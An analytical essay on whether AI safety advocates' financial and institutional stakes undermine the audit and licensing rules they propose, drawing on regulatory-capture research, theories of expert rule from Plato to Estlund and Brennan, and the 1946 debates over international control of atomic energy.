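# Conflicts of interest among AI safety advocates and the legitimacy of the rules they propose

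## How a proposal can benefit the people who propose it

AI safety advocates warn that advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and press for rules to prevent it. They include academics, charities, government officials and some frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models). Since 2023 they have called for licences, safety tests, independent audits and slower development. Many of them would gain money, market position or authority if governments adopted these measures.

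AI safety advocates who stand to benefit from the rules they propose have a conflict of interest, meaning that a secondary interest, such as money or power, could improperly influence their duty to judge or advise. Some critics have concluded that the advocates' warnings are a sales pitch, and others that the rules would mainly serve the people who wrote them. Defenders answer that the people who understand a dangerous technology best will nearly always have some stake in it. Similar disputes arose over atomic energy, genetic engineering and pandemic policy.

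### Who gains from a safety audit

A mandatory safety audit requires a developer to let an outside organisation examine its models and safety practices. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of Illinois, California and New York, and the audit requirement is the main difference between the Illinois bill and the others, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), includes a national version. It would require large developers to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk.

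Developers would pay for the audit but could still benefit from it. A fee that a market leader barely notices may keep a small rival out of the market. A federal audit can also replace rules that a developer would like less. The FRONTIER Act would preempt, or displace, some state laws on the same matter, and one national regime may cost developers less than several state ones. An audit can also improve a developer's reputation, since a hospital choosing between two models will find it easier to defend buying the audited one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, endorsed the audit plan, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The endorsement is equally consistent with a commercial motive and a sincere one.

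Mandatory audits give auditors customers who are required to buy. Cybersecurity Dive reported that an earlier federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain a licensed auditor. That draft called for two audits a year and shielded auditors from liability, according to IAPP. The FRONTIER Act calls for one audit a year. At the same price per audit, that change alone would halve the auditors' sales, so an auditor who testified for two audits a year would have had a financial interest in the outcome.

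Other gains are harder to value in money. Many of the tests auditors need do not exist yet, so a legal duty to audit strengthens the case for grants to the research groups that would invent them. A donor who pays for that research may own shares in a developer that expects to pass the audits easily. Experts whose warnings led to a licensing law are the obvious candidates to run the scheme, sit on its advisory board and testify about its amendments. The influence they would gain is an interest even if it brings them no extra income.

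All these parties could also lose from the audit. A developer may fail it, and an auditor may lose a client by reporting honestly. Each party's incentive depends on the net gain it expects, which outsiders can seldom see.

### Interest, bias and bad faith

An interest depends only on a person's situation. An auditor who would win contracts under the FRONTIER Act has one as soon as the bill appears, before she has formed any opinion of it. Her judgement is biased if the prospect of those contracts leads her to rate the danger of unaudited models higher than the evidence supports. She acts in bad faith if she says audits are necessary while believing that they are not.

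Critics of AI companies often prove an interest and then write as if they had proved bad faith. Interest, bias and bad faith are separate charges that need different evidence. An auditor with an interest in the outcome can still judge well, and a biased auditor can be sincere, so her sincerity doesn't show that she is unbiased. A contract or a share register is enough to establish an interest. To show bias, a critic has to compare the auditor's judgements with those of similar people who have nothing to gain, or with what later happened. Showing bad faith usually takes private documents that contradict the public statements.

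A conflict of interest can also damage a rule's legitimacy, which can be normative or perceived. A rule or ruler has normative legitimacy if it has the right to be obeyed, and perceived legitimacy if the people governed believe it has that right. Both are separate from the rule's quality, since a legislature with full authority can enact a useless audit. Suppose a developer secretly drafts the audit law and legislators pass it unread. Citizens may fairly object that nobody answerable to them made the decision, even if they would have chosen the same law. They may also trust the law completely until the secret comes out and despise it afterwards, even though its text is the same.

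### Why profit does not make a claim false

It is a fallacy to infer that a claim is false because the people making it profit from it. Whether audits catch dangerous flaws depends on the audits and the flaws, not on what the auditor earns. Similarly, a plumber may be right about a leak that he will be paid to fix.

A rule that benefits industry is not necessarily bad for everyone else. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model with two kinds of company, one that develops a base model and one that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, badly designed minimum requirements lowered overall safety because the developer did less and relied on the adapter's legal duties. Better-aimed rules raised safety and could leave both companies better off. Readers cannot use the model to tell which kind of rule a given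 bill contains.

An advocate's interest in a proposal starts to matter when listeners cannot check the advocate's claims for themselves. Much of the evidence about a frontier model is confidential, and the rest takes training to interpret, so the public and most legislators have to rely on testimony. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and seek it from dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer.

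Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much an expert's interest in a proposal should lower trust in her recommendation. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that audits would prevent serious harm, and then hears an expert recommend them. If disinterested experts recommend audits 90% of the time when audits work and 10% of the time when they do not, a disinterested expert's recommendation should raise the listener's estimate to 90%. Now suppose the expert owns an auditing business, and would recommend audits 95% of the time if they work and 60% of the time if they do not. Her recommendation should raise the estimate only to about 61%. If she would recommend audits whether or not they work, the estimate should stay at 50%.

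The figures are invented, but the limit they illustrate is general. Self-interest can reduce a recommendation's value as evidence to zero, but it cannot turn the recommendation into evidence for the opposite view unless the expert is more likely to recommend audits when they fail than when they work. Self-interest also weakens only the claims that the listener takes on trust. If the expert publishes her data and other people can rerun her tests, they can judge the tests without considering her motives.

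### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the interests of those it regulates instead of the public interest. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of it in 1971. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, explain that companies with concentrated stakes have stronger reasons to influence a rule than consumers whose stakes are spread thin. Suppose a rule gives five companies $20 million each and costs 100 million customers $2 each. The companies gain $100 million in total, and the customers lose $200 million. Such a rule can pass without bribery, because each company has good reason to hire lobbyists and no customer will spend an afternoon fighting over $2.

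In Stigler's version of regulatory capture, established companies want strict rules because they keep newcomers out. Later scholars widened the term to cover rules that industry has weakened. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, call a policy captured only if the outcome is against the public interest and industry influence produced it. By this definition, a good rule that companies lobbied for is not capture, and neither is a bad rule that legislators devised without industry's help. A captured audit law might set a fee that only the largest companies can pay, let developers write the auditors' standards, create an agency with no money to read the reports, or replace a strong state audit with a weak federal one.

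Companies rarely win such rules by asking for them in their own name. The economist Bruce Yandle called the usual alliance behind them "bootleggers and Baptists", after the laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups did not need to meet, and the Baptists could be wholly sincere.

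An essay from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to AI. It treats safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers, though it grants that many of the advocates are "undoubtedly sincere". The essay argues that developers have a motive to seek relief from competition, because technical leadership has passed among five or six companies, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. But it names no AI rule that incumbents have obtained in this way, and it recommends replacing government regulation with private governance, which would also benefit some parties.

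*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a single government regulator for AI, but it describes the technology industry as "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It says other groups might try to sway a regulator, including lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry, whose incomes AI may threaten.

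### What a $10 million audit does to competition

The commercial logic behind the bootlegger's position is called "raising rivals' costs." A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more.

Suppose that an audit costs every developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.1% of sales for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 50% for a start-up with $20 million, which will probably close or sell itself. Suppose also that the large company keeps 30 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. If it gains the customers of two such start-ups, worth $40 million in sales, it earns $12 million, which more than covers the cost of its own audit. If it gains the customers of ten, it earns $60 million.

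An exemption for small companies changes the result. The table applies the $500 million revenue threshold from the earlier federal draft to the same imaginary fee.

| Annual revenue | Audit cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Audit cost with companies up to $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0 |
| $100 million | 10% | 0 |
| Just over $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

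The start-up now pays nothing and the giant still pays $10 million, so between those two companies the rule favours the newcomer. The remaining barrier is at the threshold. A company with $490 million in revenue and a 20% profit margin earns $98 million. If it grows to $510 million, it earns $102 million but has only $92 million left after paying for the audit. It has to reach $540 million in revenue to make $98 million again, so it may prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger competitor.

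The FRONTIER Act uses a different test. According to the online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report on it, but the annual audit applies only to companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. For a company that just met both conditions, the hypothetical $10 million audit would cost 20% of its revenue but only 3% of the roughly $333 million it spends on development each year. The complaint that audits would ruin very small startups therefore fails against this bill. A complaint on behalf of well-funded challengers could still succeed, depending on what audits cost and whether the price rises with the size of the company. If the price were proportional to revenue, smaller companies would not be at a disadvantage.

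### What researchers have found about capture in AI policy

In the abstract of *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025), reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, Thomas Metcalf describes AI safety as a field with "enormous potential" for capture and promises a critique of the proposed remedies. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, his reasons are that the technology changes quickly, the companies know far more than the regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These are reasons to expect capture whether the rules are strict or weak, but they do not establish that it has happened.

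Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy in January and February 2024, when that policy was still taking shape. Most feared that industry would secure weak regulation or none, the reverse of Stigler's account. Experts named agenda-setting, the power to decide which problems policymakers discuss, as a channel of influence in 15 of the interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. Most of the experts did not think that American policy was already captured.

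The interviews record what experts thought at one time, before the three state frontier laws. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. They also showed the experts a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some of the answers.

Safety work can help a company keep regulation away. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) distinguishes "mechanisms of avoidance", which move a company's conduct outside existing law, from "mechanisms of change", which shape future law. End-to-end encryption, for example, protects users' messages, but it also spares the company the expense of answering official demands for messages it cannot read. Safety evaluations can influence future law. In 2024 Dario Amodei, head of the developer Anthropic, called the immaturity of evaluation science "a reason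 not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". He may be right, but the argument is also convenient for a company that would have to obey the legislation. Yew and Judge do not claim that the technologies fail to protect anyone. Comparing company statements with the law, as they do, can show that a safety practice is useful against regulation, but not whether the company adopted it for that reason or whether any legislator changed course.

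The largest catalogue comes from *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), which sorts the ways industry can influence regulation into 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and private meetings to retaliation against whistleblowers. The researchers found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Almost half the articles also contained an argument that the researchers considered a justification for capture, most commonly that regulation stifles innovation. Here too, most of the pressure they recorded was against regulation.

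The figure of 249 is easy to misread. Two people labelled each of the 100 articles independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. The choice of articles also mattered, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own discussion forum but in 3% of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. A private meeting counts as an instance whatever its outcome, whereas Wei and colleagues would require it to result in a harmful policy. The study is useful as a list of things to look for, but Birhane and colleagues themselves write that it does not measure the extent of capture or identify its causes.

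*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments about AI that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to American federal agencies. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the rest. This suggests caution about the claim that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. However, public comments are only one channel, and companies may prefer to raise sensitive matters in meetings.

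To prove capture, a researcher would need to know what the rule would have been without the companies' influence and have a standard of the public interest by which to judge the rule. Neither is easy to establish. Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, note that a rule can match one group's wishes without having been captured by that group. And when Wei and colleagues asked their experts what AI regulation should achieve, they collected 14 different goals. Someone who puts innovation first and someone who puts preventing harm first may agree on every fact about who lobbied for an audit law and still disagree about whether it was captured.

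### The interests of those who oppose regulation

A company that defeats an audit law avoids the cost of audits and keeps its information private. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, reported that some in the industry objected to the audits and data-sharing in the earlier federal draft. They may have been right about the burden, but they would also have borne it. Birhane and colleagues cite pledges of tens of millions of dollars for political campaigning in favour of "industry-friendly policies", with backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg.

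The accusation of capture can be self-serving too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies and investors who make it, since discrediting a law as a plot by incumbents would spare them from having to obey it. Academic critics of the industry also have funders. Birhane's laboratory discloses in the paper that it has grants from the MacArthur Foundation, the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative and others.

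The same discount applies to testimony from all of these parties, so a start-up investor's claim that audits are a barrier to competition should be discounted as much as an auditor's claim that they are essential. A conflict of interest can leave testimony with no weight, but it can't turn it into evidence against the claim. The discount should also be smaller where others can check the claim. For example, anyone can compare a start-up's revenue and spending with the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act. If the start-up falls below them, it owes no audit fee this year, so its investor's objection has to rest on what the company will owe once it grows.

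## Whether experts should rule: the guardianship argument and the control of atomic energy

When experts only give testimony, their listeners can discount it and still make the decision themselves. A more ambitious proposal is that if only a few people understand a dangerous technology, perhaps they should control it. Political theorists call this guardianship, meaning rule by a minority claimed to be better qualified, by knowledge and virtue, than the general public. A licensing board of AI specialists that could forbid a company to train a model would have a small part of that power, so the old arguments about guardianship also apply to it, though with less force.

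### Plato's argument and its premises

Plato set out the classic case for rule by experts in the *Republic*, written in Athens in the fourth century BC. A sick person consults a doctor rather than asking the neighbours to vote on the treatment. Plato thought that governing was also a skill, which few people have the talent or patience to learn, so he concluded that cities would be well governed only if philosophers became kings or kings became philosophers. He also saw the danger of a conflict of interest. His guardians could own no land, houses or gold, because he expected guardians with private wealth to become the city's masters instead of its protectors.

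Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, revived the argument for the nuclear age in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture that he gave in Chile and drew from the book, named three qualifications for guardians. They need moral understanding, so that they know what the public good is. They need virtue, by which Dahl meant both the capacity and the will to pursue that good. They also need technical knowledge of how to bring it about. In full, the argument has four premises:

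1. Governing well takes moral understanding, virtue and technical knowledge.
2. A few people have all three to a much higher degree than everyone else.
3. The rest of the people can identify those few and put them in power.
4. Whoever is best qualified to govern ought to govern.

Defenders of guardianship rarely state the third premise, but without it the argument recommends rulers whom nobody can find.

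Dahl treated guardianship as a serious rival to democracy. He found versions of it in Confucius and in Lenin's theory of a party with special knowledge of the laws of history. Many brutal regimes have used it as an excuse, but he did not think this refuted it, since democratic ideas would also look poor if judged by their worst abuses. He had seen its appeal by 1953, when he wrote, in an essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), that democratic politics was plainly failing to work well on atomic energy. *Democracy and its critics* (Dahl, 1989) has one chapter on guardianship and another criticising it.

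### Dahl's objections

Dahl argued that the hardest decisions about nuclear weapons are moral, even though the weapons look like the best case for guardians because few subjects are so technical and none has such large consequences. He listed five such decisions: whether a nuclear war could ever be justified, whether a government may threaten one in order to prevent it, when (if ever) to use the weapons, which targets are permissible, and when it would be better to give in than to fight on. A physicist can estimate how many people a bomb would kill, but nobody can work out from that estimate whether to threaten them with it. Dahl saw no reason to think that the few people who made American nuclear policy had unusual moral ability, and he suspected that their specialised work might even dull it.

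Dahl also doubted that technical knowledge is broad enough for governing. Specialists know one subject well and are ignorant of most others. He proposed that anyone who claimed to have mastered the whole art of government should explain his policies in a dozen fields and have experts in each field judge the answers. Experts also rely on assumptions about how the world behaves that no science has established. American planners, for instance, fitted missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Critics warned, on little more than common sense, that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, arms control became harder, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single-warhead missiles.

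Expertise can't settle some choices. Dahl borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which an unusual flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so the choice depends on how much risk one is willing to take with other people's lives. Most people picked the first programme when the options were described this way, but the second when the same options were worded differently, and sophisticated respondents changed their minds as often as naive ones.

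Dahl's objection about virtue is that true guardians would hold their authority permanently, so the people could remove bad ones only by revolution. Voters delegate authority to officials, who sometimes abuse it, but the voters can take it back. Dahl cited Lord Acton's warning that power tends to corrupt, and John Stuart Mill's that people are safe from others only so far as they can protect themselves. Dahl called these practical judgements, not laws, but thought the twentieth century supported them. He observed that no authoritarian regime had found a satisfactory way to identify and train guardians or to remove those who turned out badly.

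These objections vary in strength. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, replies to Dahl that governing takes virtues and skills which some people inevitably develop further than others, and this is hard to deny. The poor moral credentials of nuclear strategists may only mean that they were the wrong guardians. The objection about permanence is stronger, because it holds however able the guardians are. It also leaves room for experts with limited powers, which is consistent with Dahl's wish to keep the technicians under political control rather than exclude them.

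### Why being right does not make someone the boss

The philosopher David Estlund concedes much more to the guardians than Dahl did but still denies that they have a right to rule. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) divides the case for rule by the knowledgeable, which he calls epistocracy, into three claims: some political decisions really are better than others, a few people know better than the rest which ones those are, and their knowledge gives them authority over everyone else. He accepts the first two, the second at least for the sake of argument, and rejects the third. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the jump from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy".

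Plato's comparison of rulers to doctors does not show that experts should rule. A doctor is entitled to operate mainly because the patient has consented, and her superior knowledge is only his reason for consenting. Most people have never consented to the government that rules them, so its authority has to come from something other than consent.

For Estlund it has to come from a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept. A crazy or vicious point of view does not qualify. Someone who believes that his race has a right to rule the others will reject political equality, and his objection counts for nothing. But a point of view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if the pope had a direct line to God's will, Estlund argues, it would not follow that a state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Guardians fail this requirement because any list of the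 wise will provoke reasonable disagreement, including a list that happens to be correct. (Estlund's "authority" corresponds to normative legitimacy. He keeps the word "legitimacy" for the moral permission to issue and enforce commands.)

Estlund tests the requirement on Mill's version of epistocracy, the most attractive he can find. Mill proposed to give everyone at least one vote and educated people more than one. Estlund grants that a good education helps people to vote wisely, but the educated may also share a class or a prejudice that does more harm than their education does good. A reformer could answer by giving the extra votes to an educated group that matches the population by race, class and gender. A critic might still suspect that this group includes too many people with some bias that nobody can measure or has yet thought of. Estlund does not think this suspicion unreasonable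 enough to dismiss, given how privileged groups have behaved in the past.

Reasonable people also doubt that majorities decide well, so democracy might seem to fail the same requirement. Estlund replies that unequal votes create an extra form of subordination, which needs its own justification. A person with fewer votes is formally and permanently ranked below certain other people, whereas a voter who loses this year may win next year. The weakest part of his argument is its reliance on the word "qualified", because he offers no general test of which views qualify and says he will draw the line on particular matters as the argument requires. A defender of expert rule could fairly object that this lets him draw it wherever it suits him.

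### Brennan's defence of rule by the knowledgeable

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, made the best-known recent case for epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016). The strongest form of his argument starts from a jury. If the jurors in a murder trial ignore the evidence, fail to understand it or take bribes, the defendant can demand a new trial even if he is guilty. Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint against a badly informed electorate. An election also imposes its result by force on people who did not choose it, and the stakes may be higher than in any trial. He concludes that every citizen has a right to competent, good-faith decisions from those who exercise power over him.

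This argument avoids the expert/boss fallacy because Brennan claims that ignorance disqualifies people from ruling others, not that knowledge entitles anyone to rule. He asks what gives an ill-informed majority the right to rule. His argument also doesn't require Plato's philosopher kings. A country could keep its elected legislature and give the power to veto laws to a council open to anyone who passed a test of basic political knowledge. Brennan expects such schemes to suffer abuses, as democracies do, and would choose between them and democracy by their results.

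Estlund thinks unequal power needs special justification, while Brennan thinks incompetent power does, even when it is shared equally. If voters' ignorance does grave and measurable harm, Estlund's default in favour of equality can look complacent. But Brennan's jury analogy also counts against experts who have something to gain. A judge would remove a juror who owned shares in a company that could profit from the verdict, however well the juror understood the evidence. By the same reasoning, a brilliant engineer with shares in a reactor company is a poor choice to decide whether its reactor is safe.

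### Which premise a conflict of interest attacks

A conflict of interest casts doubt on an expert's virtue, though not on her technical knowledge. More seriously, it casts doubt on the public's ability to confirm that virtue. When the results of a decision come quickly, people can judge the expert by them. A surgeon whose patients keep dying will lose her reputation. A reactor's worst accident may never happen, or may happen after the person who approved the reactor has retired, so the public has to judge her by her character and circumstances. If she holds shares in the company building the reactor, she may still have all the virtue that Plato asked for, but the public cannot tell whether her approval was honest or corrupt.

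Estlund deliberately leaves this difficulty out. He assumes that the knowledgeable have at least as much good faith as the typical citizen, enough for their knowledge to do some good, and argues that they still lack authority. It follows that removing the conflict of interest would not give them authority.

If the engineer sold her shares, gave up consulting and promised never to work for a reactor company, Plato would be satisfied about her conflicts of interest, and Brennan might be too, if her decisions turned out better than the voters'. On Dahl's account, there would be less reason to doubt her virtue, but she would know no more about how much danger a town should accept in return for cheap electricity, and it would still be impossible to remove her if she were a guardian. On Estlund's account, her testimony would be more credible, but she would have no more right to rule.

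Critics of AI companies often treat two separate complaints as one. The first is that the people proposing the rules will profit from them. Divestment (giving up the asset that creates the interest) could answer this. The second is that nobody chose these people to make rules for everyone else. This complaint applies equally to a specialist with no money at stake, and only authorisation by the people affected, or by their representatives, can answer it.

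### Advising, drafting and deciding

Experts can have very different amounts of power over a rule. For example, an AI auditor who stands to win contracts from a mandatory audit law may tell a legislative committee that models need audits, write the bill, or sit on the board that decides which developers pass.

An adviser leaves the decision to legislators, who can consult another expert or decline to act on her advice. Her conflict of interest makes her testimony weaker evidence, but Estlund's objection doesn't apply to her because she has no authority over anyone. Most government advisory bodies on AI have this role, at least formally.

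Drafting a bill gives an expert more influence than testifying about it, because she chooses its definitions, its thresholds and which options to leave out. Legislators can amend the text, but they may not know enough to notice what is missing, or to ask why the bill requires an audit and not, say, liability for damage. A conflict of interest does more harm in drafting than in testimony, because it can shape a clause that no one thinks to question. Formally, though, the draft binds nobody until the legislature enacts it. The molecular biologists who drafted safety rules for their own laboratories in the 1970s were in a similar position.

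Giving experts the power to decide removes that check. If the auditor sits on the board, her view is the rule, and a developer that disagrees has to obey or go to court. The objections from conflict of interest and from lack of authority then both apply fully. Dahl's distinction between delegated and surrendered power still matters, though. A board is an agent of democratic government if a legislature created it and can replace its members, and courts can review its decisions. A board that no one could overrule would be a guardian in the full sense. A conflict of interest is dangerous on either board, but people outside the board can do something about it only in the first case.

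### The scientists' plan to own the world's uranium

The United States faced these questions in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. In the government's official account of how the bomb was made, the physicist Henry Smyth had already written that the questions the bomb raised "are not technical questions; they are political and social questions". He argued that the people should decide them through their representatives. Secrecy made this difficult, since the representatives could not know much of what the scientists knew.

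Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to find a way to keep atomic energy from being used for weapons. The committee took on five consultants. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history prepared for Congress, describes how they worked. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bomb. Chester Barnard was president of New Jersey Bell Telephone, and Harry Winne was a vice-president of General Electric who had taken part in the bomb project. The fifth, Charles Thomas, came from Monsanto Chemical, according to Atomic Archive's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*.

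Three of the five were business executives, and two of their companies had a direct stake in atomic work. Monsanto was running the government's laboratory at Oak Ridge, and General Electric took over the government's plutonium production site at Hanford later that year.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) nevertheless recommended a plan that would have shut private companies out of much of the industry. An international authority would take over the dangerous stages of atomic energy, beginning with the ore. It would have to own uranium and thorium, or control them through leases, wherever they occurred in useful quantities. A Department of Energy history credits Oppenheimer with the idea of controlling the mines.

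Uranium passes through many of the same steps on its way to a power station as on its way to a bomb. If countries ran their own plants and merely promised not to make weapons, an inspector who found a country refining uranium would have to guess its intentions. Checking every stage in every country would take a huge number of highly trained inspectors, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would want to spend their lives as policemen. Under international ownership, a government caught running its own uranium mine would have broken the agreement, whatever it said the ore was for. Other countries would have time to react, because mining comes so early in the process. The scarcity of rich deposits would also make the agreement easier to enforce.

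The executives' commercial interests do not explain this part of the plan very well. Other parts suited industry better. Countries and private companies could run "safe" reactors under licence, using "denatured" fuel, which was contaminated to make it hard to turn into a bomb. Scientists also stood to gain, because the authority would carry out research and physicists like Oppenheimer were its natural recruits. The consultants included research partly because they thought policing alone would not attract talented staff.

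The public had little chance of checking the technical claims. The consultants recommended keeping thorium out of reactors but did not say why, because it was still secret that a reactor can turn thorium into a fissionable form of uranium. The public also had to take it on trust that denaturing would work, and 25 years later Wu found that nobody had yet demonstrated it in practice. The consultants had warned that new discoveries might undermine denaturing, but the whole scheme of safe private reactors depended on it.

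Overconfidence in a new idea explains this convenient mistake just as well as the industry ties of the men from General Electric and Monsanto do. Oppenheimer, who had no industrial employer, signed the same report.

### Baruch's advisers and the dispute over the mines

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present American policy to the United Nations. Wu thinks the main reason was Baruch's high reputation in Congress. Baruch knew little about atomic physics. He did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's plan, and he insisted on changes.

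His advisers included two bankers, John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt, and a mining engineer, Fred Searls, who was a senior figure at Newmont Mining. According to *American Prometheus* (2005), Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's biography of Oppenheimer, Newmont had a stake in uranium, and both Baruch and Byrnes had invested in the company. If so, the men revising a plan to take over the world's uranium mines had a clear conflict of interest.

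Searls told Baruch that the authority would find it much harder to manage all the sources of uranium than the consultants supposed. Wu recounts that mining executives sought Baruch out to make the same case. One of them predicted that international management would upset wages and cause endless trouble between staff of different nationalities. Hancock argued that international ownership violated the rights of private enterprise. He also said that some countries produced uranium as a by-product of other mining on which their economies depended, and would never give it up. He preferred national mines with strict inspection. Acheson answered that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard, and he and Hancock never settled the matter.

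Baruch's final proposal was a compromise. In his speech of June 1946, printed as *The Baruch Plan*, he asked for "managerial control or ownership" of all dangerous atomic activities, which left room for arrangements short of ownership. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable to the Australian government, relays another passage from the proposal, in which the authority would use "various forms of ownership, dominion, licenses, operation, inspection", and otherwise interfere as little as possible with existing private and corporate relationships. Mine owners had reason to welcome that limit on interference. But the consultants had also allowed for leases in place of ownership, so the two plans differed less than the quarrel suggests.

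The mining interest may have caused the change, since the objections came from people who knew the mining business and in some cases profited from it, and the wording moved in their direction. That would establish an interest but falls well short of establishing bias, because people with no mines to protect had reasons to say the same things. Hancock's defence of private enterprise was a common opinion among American bankers, and anybody could check his practical point about by-products. James Conant and General Leslie Groves, two members of Acheson's committee, had also complained that the consultants made too little of inspection. The best evidence that money caused the change would be letters or diaries in which the advisers connected the plan with their investments.

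The American government had a far larger interest in uranium than any company did. The United States and its partners secured uranium through a joint body, the Combined Development Trust. In a letter about the trust, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, Groves (1945) calculated that the partners controlled 97% of the output of the countries then producing uranium. An international authority would have ended that advantage, and a banker, a general and a mining engineer could all be reluctant to give it up even if they owned no mining shares. After a briefing from Oppenheimer, Hancock noted in *Memorandum of Conversation* that the task was easier because there were "no vested interests outside of our own".

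The plan did not fail because of the mines either. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bernard Baruch* quotes Acheson as saying that Baruch "pretty well ruined the whole thing", but Baruch's most provocative addition was a demand that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it and proposed instead that countries first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones, all of them American at the time, within three months. The Soviet Union also opposed international ownership, so the consultants' original version would probably have fared no better. Oppenheimer himself had told Hancock that the proposed system was entirely incompatible with the Russian one.

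Baruch, a banker whose advisers were suspect, was right about denaturing when he warned the United Nations that the public seemed to overestimate it. His interest in one part of the plan did not stop him from judging another part better than the physicists had.

None of these men had a guardian's power inside the United States. The consultants drafted a plan, Acheson's committee made them revise it, and Baruch then rewrote it. But Baruch had to promise the chairman of the Senate's foreign relations committee in writing that he would agree to nothing without the consent of Congress. In return, the chairman pledged to confirm him without a hearing, so no senator questioned Baruch in public about his advisers or investments. The consultants declined to stay on under Baruch, partly because they wanted to remain free to criticise him.

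The proposed authority would have owned or controlled dangerous activities all over the world, and a country that tried to take back its own mines would have faced punishment it could not veto. In Dahl's terms, this is much closer to surrendering power than to delegating it. The consultants believed the danger justified it, and they may have been right, but their expertise could not settle whether the citizens of other countries were obliged to agree.

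### The commission that promoted and policed nuclear power

At home, Congress created a permanent Atomic Energy Commission through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Under the act, the government owned and controlled fissionable material, and the commission was also to assist and foster private research. The president appointed its five members. To limit their personal conflicts of interest, Congress barred them from any other business or employment (Atomic Energy Commission, 1947).

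This rule dealt with the members' private incomes but not with a conflict between the duties Congress gave them. In 1954 a new act allowed private companies to own and operate nuclear reactors under licence. The commission now had to encourage the industry and also protect the public from it. Even a commissioner with no shares or second salary would look like a failure if no company had built a reactor after ten years, and each licence refused on safety grounds made this more likely.

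In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to the Atomic Energy Commission to build an experimental fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes, on the shore of Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. The commission's own advisory committee on reactor safety wrote that it did not have enough information to be confident that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The commission withheld the committee's letter from the public and granted a construction permit that August. Trade unions sued. The commission argued that the permit allowed only construction, and that the companies would have to prove the reactor safe before they could start it. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but no one was injured.

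The commission's two-stage argument was respectable, and the Supreme Court accepted it, but critics took the case as proof that the promoters had overruled the safety experts. Keeping the letter from the public damaged the commission most. It had an evident motive to hide bad news about an industry it was supposed to build up, so outsiders could not tell whether it had weighed the warning honestly. The same decision would have been easier to believe if an agency with no duty to promote reactors had made it and published the letter.

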